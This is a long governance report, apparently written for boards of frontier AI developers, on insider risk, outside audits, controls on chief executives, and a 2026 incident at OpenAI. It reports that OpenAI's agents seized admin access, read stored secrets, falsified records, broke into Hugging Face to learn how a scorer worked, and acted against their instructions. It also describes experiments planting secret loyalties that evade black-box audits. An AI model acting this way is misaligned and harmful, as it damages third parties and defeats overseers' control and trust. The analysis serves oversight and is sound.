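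A board would learn very little about insiders from a level 1 audit, because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. Level 2 is the lowest level that would probably expose the overlong access list. Even levels 3 and 4 are meant mainly to catch a company that deceives its auditors. They would not rule out a dishonest engineer at an honest company, because the engineer's permitted use of a model may look like ordinary work.

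Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and level 3 possibly by early 2027 if investment began soon. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from its recommendations but also know from experience what developers refuse to show them.

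### Audit laws in Illinois and California

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about insiders will depend on what the auditors have to examine. If they only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a specific one.

California has legislated on who may do this work through SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and an early version of AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such rules could keep out unqualified or compromised auditors, but a qualified auditor can still accept a contract that does not mention insiders.

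### Assessors inside OpenAI

Developers have begun to admit outside assessors voluntarily. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026 and linked the agreements to the outside assessments it had promised in the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
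| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run at first; the two have not settled the scope of a broader test of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only employees use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

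Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest other employees to interview, but it may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes a further term that lets Apollo tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

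OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more in September, when he pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company dismissed him, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". He knows the arrangements well but has a dispute with the company.

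Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the individual researchers and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. thezvi welcomes the four projects as useful research but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

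OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved and request official statements about things they had learned informally. This answers part of the complaint about interviews, but OpenAI still controls who speaks to assessors.

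If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A company has good reason to know who is discussing its secrets with outsiders, but this rule matters a great deal for insider risk. An engineer who suspected a senior colleague of copying weights would be unwise to rely on an assessor to keep the conversation private, and would do better to use the anonymous channel to the board.

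### Assessors inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR considerably more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, gives the details. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

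Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest tier examine a narrow subject and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there with a review of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of examined practice behind them. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so he has some interest in recommending more scrutiny, but six people cannot read everything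 that thousands of employees and their AI agents produce. They will have to choose what to examine, and insider controls may not be a high priority.

### Whether any assessor checks human insiders

All four assessments at OpenAI concern how models behave and whether the safeguards on models work, and none is about people. The same was true of the earlier outside tests of GPT-5 listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which covered subjects such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

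Some of this work could help indirectly. Apollo will examine whether models have attempted subversion while employees were using them, and the records might also show an employee asking a model for something harmful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents during a pilot review in July and August 2026. A dishonest engineer might have used such a weakness to carry out misuse through an agent undetected. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

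METR's work at Anthropic is the most likely to cover human insiders, because METR is allowed to publish findings about the company's incidents and practices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. That could include its commitments on weight security, although METR specialises in evaluating models. A finding that Anthropic met ASL-3 would still not cover sophisticated insiders.

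Many developers also hold general security certificates, such as SOC 2 or those based on ISO standards. These can show that a company manages access in an orderly way, but not how many people can copy an unreleased model or what employees ask a helpful-only version to do.

A board that wants an outside opinion on human insiders will therefore have to commission one. Penetration testing and security assessment are much older markets than AI evaluation, so qualified firms are easier to find. The committee could ask one firm to simulate an insider's attack and another to check permissions and logs. Brundage and colleagues warn that such work can leave gaps if it is separate from the main AI audit, and they want the lead auditor to see all the results. The committee should also see them, without redactions. After the pilot review, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad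 summary.

### Who counts as independent

The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator without specifying who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow assignment and receive a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules. Her example is still realistic, and Brundage and colleagues, most of whom do not work for audit firms, reach similar conclusions.

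Payment is the hardest part of keeping auditors independent. Auditors who depend on a client for their income have a reason to keep it happy, even if their fee does not depend on the result. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client. For a specialist firm with $20 million in annual fees, a $1 million audit at level 2 would make up 5% of its income, and a $4 million audit at level 3 would make up 20%. Deeper audits therefore make it harder for a small firm to remain independent. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that oversees American financial auditors, and urge research into payment that does not come directly from the company under audit.

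METR avoids the problem by taking no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (in French). It relies on donations and public institutions, which may not provide enough to pay for audits of every developer. Accenture is harder to consider independent, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, and it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's board could ask how Accenture meets these criteria.

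Directors can stop managers from choosing their own assessor without waiting for new standards. In listed American companies, the audit committee, rather than management, hires the financial auditor. A safety committee could likewise choose the outside assessor, approve the assignment and read the draft at the same time as the executives. It could also refuse any firm that had sold advice on the same controls in the past few years.

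### The risk of letting more people in

Every assessor with access to internal systems is another potential insider threat. Developers worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. METR works with several developers, so a spy who recruited one of its employees might learn about more than one company. Evaluators can reduce this risk by assigning different staff to each developer, as law firms and advisers sometimes do when they handle rivals' confidential information.

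OpenAI took strict precautions in the pilot review. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, OpenAI employees accompanied both on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building. Gomez and colleagues also suggest closed digital workspaces that prevent copying, access that ends on a set date, and records of everything an auditor opens.

If the chief security officer can see from these records which logs an assessor is reading, a security team with something to hide will know where the assessor is about to look. Internal audit could keep the records instead and show them to security staff only if there are grounds to suspect the assessor.

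The access that assessors need also depends on what they are assessing. Someone studying a model's hidden reasoning may need to work closely with the model, while someone checking who can steal it needs the permissions, the logs and a harmless file to test copying with, but not the weights. At the company in the worked example, six assessors of the second kind would be added to the building's visitor list without being able to copy the model, and the audit removed that ability from 253 people.

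## When the insider is the chief executive or a founder

The audit in that example succeeded partly because nobody powerful tried to stop it. A chief executive who wanted a private copy of the weights could have told the head of infrastructure to leave one account off the list, or replaced the chief security officer with someone more compliant. Chief executives appoint the people who grant access, set the pay of the people who watch for misuse, and usually decide what goes into the board's papers. Most controls on insiders rely on somebody senior being able to refuse a request, and few employees will refuse a chief executive who can dismiss them.

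Misuse is also harder to define when the insider runs the company. An engineer who copies the weights without approval has broken a rule, but a chief executive can approve the copy or change the rule. A board therefore has to consider the purpose of an action as well as whether it was approved. A leader might use a helpful-only model to investigate a journalist or a troublesome director, order staff to slant a chatbot's political answers, or have the security team identify the author of an anonymous complaint. Nobody has publicly proved that the head of a frontier developer used an internal model in this way. If one did, the board would be the only body inside the company with the authority to intervene.

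### The argument that leaders could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a handful of people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take control of a country. Coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, but sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead.

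The first of the argument's three parts is exclusive access. Many employees can use a developer's strongest models today, but executives could restrict the next ones on security grounds and exempt themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. One person might then have a capacity for planning, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could match.

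Next, AI systems that obey the chief executive replace the engineers who might have objected or called a reporter. The chief executive can then have those systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which appears to serve its users but secretly advances the chief executive's interests. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually an army or a government buys a system that has it.

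Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raised a related danger in the same month. They think a company that uses AI to speed up its own research could gather economic and political power without outsiders noticing, because the models doing that work would be used only inside the company. Democratic institutions could gradually weaken as a result, even if no leader set out to stage a coup.

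### How well each step holds up

Davidson and colleagues say that all of this depends on AI much more capable than the models of April 2025. Their argument covers leaders' means and opportunity, not their motives, and they make no claim about how many would try it.

Exclusive access requires both secrecy within the company and a lead over its competitors. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, but they also report evidence against this. One dataset of models that were among the most expensive of their time includes four developers in the two decades to 2020 and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, which helps rivals catch up. If competitors had similar models, a chief executive would face opponents with similar help. A short lead could still matter if AI began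 to automate its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, but this is one researcher's forecast of an unprecedented event.

Evidence that AI is replacing staff has grown quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Human review has become rare. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer from this that people review roughly 0.0001% or less of what the agents do.

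They worry about AI agents escaping human control and do not discuss disloyal executives. But the engineers who no longer read the code may also miss a strange order from the top. For now, people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, so anyone plotting at one of these companies would have to get past many colleagues.

AI systems might also refuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that developers face pressure to make AI systems obey the law and ethical rules, but they worry about a system trained to follow any legal instruction, because inserting a hidden loyalty might not be illegal.

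Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small, openly available models to covertly favour one politician in certain conversations, then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty by prompting the models. None worked unless the testers knew whom the models favoured, and even then the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the planted examples, though less precisely when these were rare.

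These models had up to 32 billion parameters, and their loyalty appeared only in narrow circumstances. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of related work, treats as an open question whether current methods could produce a model that decides when and how to help the person it is loyal to. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to do this well, but may gain both soon. The experiments therefore support the claim that ordinary testing can miss a simple loyalty, but they provide little evidence about whether a chief executive could build one that spreads through several generations of models.

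A model can also favour its maker's owner even if nobody planned it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a publicly available frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI changed the model's instructions and said it had been trying to match the company's views because it had none of its own. The searches made this preference visible to users, who could not have seen it if training had built it into the model's answers.

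The last steps are the most speculative. Governments or armies would have to rely on the compromised systems, or the plotter would need a model that could take over the government or military systems already in use. The plotter would also have to trust the AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that an AI that only pretended to obey might help with a coup and then take power itself, so a careful leader would have reason to hesitate.

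Directors can reasonably doubt that anyone will ever complete this sequence. They can still adopt the controls against it, because most of those controls would also stop a chief executive from spying on a critic. Directors need stronger evidence to justify the controls that slow research the most.

### Controls that bind the chief executive

Giving many people access to the strongest research models conflicts with the ordinary security advice to limit access to prevent theft. Davidson and colleagues want many employees and auditors to be able to use these models so that no leader has exclusive access. The board can meet both goals by separating permission to copy the models from permission to use them. For example, 40 people might be able to copy a model's weights while 2,000 can send it requests through a system that records everything.

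No one, including the chief executive, should be able to access the weights or helpful-only models on their own. Two people should approve each request. The chief executive could persuade two subordinates with one phone call, so at least one approver should be someone whose job the board committee protects. Internal audit can test this by sending the infrastructure team an urgent request for sole access in the chief executive's name and reporting the team's response to the committee.

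Anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to get around the rule by removing the model's refusals. Davidson and colleagues suggest recording all fine-tuning and testing the resulting models, but say the problem needs more research. They also suggest that companies stop keeping helpful-only models and create one only when a particular test requires it. Anthropic could still have run its virology trial under this policy by creating a helpful-only model for the trial and deleting it afterwards.

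Records of who used a model are useful only if the person under suspicion cannot edit them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs as part of a company's basic security. The company could immediately send a copy of each entry to storage run by an outside firm under a contract with the board committee. No administrator at the company should be able to change these copies. The committee's staff could read every entry involving an executive, since there are few executives, but they would need AI to search the rest. An insider who can alter training could also compromise the monitoring model, so the committee should use a model from another developer.

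A plaintiff could demand detailed logs in a lawsuit, as Davidson and colleagues concede, and executives will object to the logs for this reason. An executive with something to hide would make the same objection, so the committee's own lawyer should decide how long to keep them.

Audits for hidden loyalties need much more access than most outside testing allows. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history. They cite an experiment in which auditors with the training data found an objective that other researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see how the company designs its models, so they would probably need wider access for such an audit.

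A board cannot judge the quality of the audit by reading the report. It could ask a separate team to plant a harmless loyalty in a test copy of the model, perhaps a preference for an invented soft-drink company, and see whether the auditors find it. The audit should take place before staff use a new model to help train the next one. Even then, a clean result means only that the auditors found nothing with the methods they had.

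With published rules for internal use, staff would know what nobody may ask a model to do. Stix and colleagues propose written policies on who may use which system, a team to monitor internal use, and a separate body to oversee decisions about it. The board committee could serve as that body and approve any change to the rules. One rule should require models to refuse when anyone, whatever their rank, asks for help evading security or giving a model a hidden loyalty, and to alert people outside management to the request. Researchers who plant hidden loyalties to study them would need an exemption, which the committee should hear about in advance.

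Publishing the rules helps an employee who has to refuse an executive, because citing a rule is easier than accusing one's boss. A developer could also put the rules in its SB 53 framework, so that secretly exempting an executive would breach the statute.

All of these controls depend on a security chief who can enforce them. The bylaws can allow only the independent directors to appoint or dismiss that person and set their pay. A chief executive could still weaken the post by moving its staff to another department, so the committee should also have to approve large cuts to the team. Because a protected security chief is also a powerful insider, internal audit has to check that person's access like anyone else's.

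Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but they hope that doing so would at least be difficult and conspicuous. If a chief executive asks to be exempt from logging because it slows him down, the directors should ask what work he needs to do without it.

### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board.

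Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, gave examples six months later. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while describing himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal stake in the fund. Toner accused him of withholding information for years and sometimes lying outright. None of her examples involved misuse of a model, but a board that learns about a major product from social media would be unlikely to find out if its chief executive were misusing a model.

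The dismissal lasted four days. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return and the board's resignation, and threatened to move to Microsoft, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, also objected, GeekWire reported. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account based on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the directors failed to persuade executives and staff that he had to go. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's statement that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the dispute. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

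Altman had often pointed out that the board could fire him and had said that no one person should be trusted with OpenAI. While the dispute was unresolved, Fortune (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, thought it a bad sign if anyone could overpower the board so easily.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. They found that the board had acted within its discretion and that its statement had accurately described its reasons. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman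 then rejoined the board.

WilmerHale worked for a committee of the board that replaced the old one, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. The firm's criticism of the process is still useful. It found that the old directors acted quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not expect the company to become unstable.

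Davidson and colleagues regard employees who can refuse orders as a check on a dangerous leader. At OpenAI, employees used that power against the directors by threatening to resign en masse. The directors had given them almost no reason to support the board instead. Such a threat would be less effective if AI agents did most of the work. That would help a board only if its interim chief executive could take control of the agents, which might be difficult because the outgoing chief executive might still have the passwords.

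A board that suspects its chief executive of misusing a model should therefore start with a step short of dismissal. The committee could have the security chief suspend the executive's access to the weights and internal models for 30 days while outside lawyers copy the logs and hear the executive's side. Staff are less likely to revolt over a suspended account than over a dismissal. If the lawyers find serious misuse, the directors will need an interim chief executive who has already agreed to serve, and as full an explanation for employees and investors as the law allows. A board that receives specific evidence of misuse and does nothing could face a claim that it breached its duty of oversight.

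Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who left, argued in a May 2024 article that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself could not reliably serve the public without regulation. In November 2026 Toner said on the podcast *Decoder* that she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether he could be trusted, she replied that the world would be in a bad position if its hopes depended on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026, in Spanish). She wants structures that involve more people with different views.

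### Founders who control the votes

OpenAI's directors lost to employees and an investor who had no legal right to overrule them. At some companies, the chief executive has that right. Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, while shares in the company's other main class carry one. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, and his carry ten votes each while the other 87 carry one, he has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%. Zuckerberg's position is similar, so he can elect or remove Meta's directors even if every other shareholder disagrees.

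Musk has the same power at SpaceX, xAI's parent company, because he holds a majority of the votes. If its directors suspended his access to Grok's system prompt, he could replace them with people who would restore it. A majority shareholder may not have to wait for the annual meeting, since some companies' rules let shareholders remove directors by signing a written consent.

Until that happens, the directors still run the company. They can dismiss the chief executive. They can also try to weaken the founder's control, but this seldom works. In 2018 the directors of CBS, the American broadcaster, planned to issue new voting shares that would have cut the Redstone family's voting power from about 80% to about 17%. A Delaware judge refused to stop the family from acting first to protect its control, and the two sides later settled.

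Delaware law places some limits on controlling shareholders. Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to block their plan to liquidate part of the business. In 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that he could do this because he reasonably believed the plan would destroy value, but also that controlling shareholders may not knowingly use their votes to harm the company. A founder who replaced directors to hide his misuse of a model would have a much weaker defence than Lampert. But a court might take years to reach that conclusion, and SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where Delaware rulings are not binding.

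Directors who expect a founder to remove them should begin with steps their successors cannot reverse. Within a day, they could have outside lawyers copy the logs, report a suspected crime to the authorities and warn any government agency that uses the affected model. They could also resign together and publicly explain why. This would leave the founder in charge, but regulators, customers and lenders would know what to ask about.

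Stronger protection has to come from outside the company or from the founder's own consent. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy order, for example, is an outside constraint on Meta. The agency said only a supermajority of Meta's board could dismiss members of its privacy committee, so Zuckerberg would risk breaching a federal order by removing them without that vote. Davidson and colleagues favour contracts with government customers, because a company cannot change those terms alone. A contract could require two-person access and outside logs, and let the customer leave if the company removed these safeguards.

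A founder could also sign a voting agreement that gives the safety committee's members fixed terms, or have the company issue a special share to independent trustees, as Anthropic did. Zuckerberg and Musk have little obvious reason to give up votes, but either might accept limits that also applied to his successor. The board should ask for those limits while it has no accusation to investigate.

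## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of board oversight

In July 2026 AI agents running inside OpenAI took administrator rights they had not been given, read hundreds of the company's stored credentials and attacked another company, Hugging Face. No executive or engineer told them to. OpenAI later published a timeline of which staff noticed what, so the case shows in unusual detail how far warnings about a misused internal system can get towards a board.

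### AI agents as insiders

The agents fit the broader definitions of an insider, such as the European Code's, which cover AI models as well as staff. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had given its agents a shared password for an internal server that supplied them with software. The agents used the server to leave each other messages, then took control of it and created administrator accounts of their own. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its security. They also replaced a trusted part of a test system with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no sign that anything had run it.

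The agents acted against their instructions, and some of them recognised this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that some agents joined the attack after reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, a motive that had little in common with greed or a grudge. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task within four hours. But they believed the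 scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built.

Background checks, exit interviews and most deterrents are useless against such a motive. Nobody can prosecute an agent, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the main message board ran short of computing budget and passed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others. About 1,200 agents used the board within a week, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, a number at which a conspiracy of employees would almost certainly have leaked.

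The agents were also much easier to catch than a careful employee. They left more than 70,000 messages and files in one place and wrote out their reasoning as they worked. But they tried to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but a board committee that relied on those logs would need to know whether they do.

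The case is weak evidence about OpenAI's ability to detect a human thief, but better evidence about how the company would respond once someone noticed a problem, because many of the same security staff, managers and directors would handle a warning about an engineer.

### From the first message to the attack

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the software server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May agents had accessed the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the server as a message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access.

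Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents overloaded the server, and it crashed late on 4 July. Investigators discovered an unauthorised administrator account on 5 July, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had put a rebuilt server into use, blocked the known weaknesses and notified the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

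On 8 July agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, saying it had notified law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

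OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity on its internal systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, eight weeks after one of its own teams had first seen agents where they should not have been.

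Nearly everything known about who noticed these events comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but accepted free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Their report therefore supports the account of what the agents did during the attack, but they did not test OpenAI's account of what its staff knew beforehand.

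### Who knew, and what the SSC could have done

The table applies four questions to each step. "Unknown" means that OpenAI's technical report does not settle the matter.

| Step | Who knew | Was there a rule to escalate? | Could the SSC have acted? | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents seen using the board and the internet | One internal team | OpenAI had a general incident plan; unknown whether it covered this | Yes, if told | None |
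| 27 June: staff let the test continue | Investigators and on-call staff | Unknown whether they had to tell a senior manager | Yes, if told | None |
| 5–6 July: server taken over and rebuilt | Investigators; their leaders did not know about the message board | Staff opened a security incident; unknown whether directors had to hear | Yes, if told | None |
| 7 July: tests resume | Unknown who approved it | Unknown | Yes, by setting conditions for the restart | None |
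| 11–13 July: attack on Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account | Nobody had raised an alarm | No | None |
| 19–21 July: discovery and disclosure | Security staff, then executives | Teams reported regularly to executives; unknown when directors heard | Yes | OpenAI later said the SSC would oversee the investigation |

Investigators found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders of incident response on 5 and 6 July. If the news had not reached the head of the response after eight days, it is unlikely to have reached part-time directors through the usual reports. The directors would have needed another source, such as their own staff reading incident records or an engineer willing to use the anonymous channel.

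The on-call staff had an excuse, since hacking tests normally produce strange network activity. But OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who see many small escapes may stop finding them notable. A committee that received a monthly count of escapes might have noticed the trend that individual teams missed.

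The restart on 7 July was the committee's best opportunity to act. By then agents had taken over a server and crashed it, so the problem was clearly more than routine test noise. A director would have learned of it on 6 July if the chair had to be told within a day about any unauthorised administrator access, whether by staff or by agents.

It might not have changed the decision. Managers could have truthfully told the chair that they had closed the routes they had found, and the agents then used a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. A better question would have been whether anyone was reading the agents' reasoning. Not For Private Gain notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine the reasoning a model writes out, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company estimates that the monitoring it has since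 installed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that estimate after it knew what to look for, but a day's warning would have been enough to switch off the test.

It is also unclear how firmly the SSC could have insisted, because its explicit power to halt covers only releases, and most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement on behalf of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but by OpenAI's account there was no release for the committee to block.

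Changes among senior staff may have blurred responsibility further. On 11 July, the day the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. There is no evidence that the change slowed the response that month, but it weakened the separation between research and risk monitoring that the European Code assumes, and so made an objection to a restart less likely.

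Under Delaware law, a shareholder would struggle to show that directors had consciously ignored these warnings, since there is no public evidence that any warning reached them. The directors now have a 37-page account of how the agents escaped and which signs staff missed, so after a similar escape they would find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after the 19 July alert. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved and secured the weights. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too. Directors who had heard on 23 July that all these workloads were off would have been misinformed for six days. This is a good reason for internal audit to confirm shutdowns by checking the systems directly.

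According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. OpenAI's technical report adds that the repairs have gone through its "established safety governance processes" and names the SSC as the body providing board-level oversight, but it does not describe anything the committee asked for, refused or changed. The committee may have been very active in private, but outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether it questioned the engineers or only read a finished report.

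In August, the company also announced a two-week training pause because of the attack and its concerns about Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

These measures were costly, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement. But Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in hacking without first making the promised update to its Preparedness Framework. The group argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it already needed them. OpenAI could reply that nobody can write detailed safeguards for capabilities that do not exist yet, but it had known since April 2025 that it would need some.

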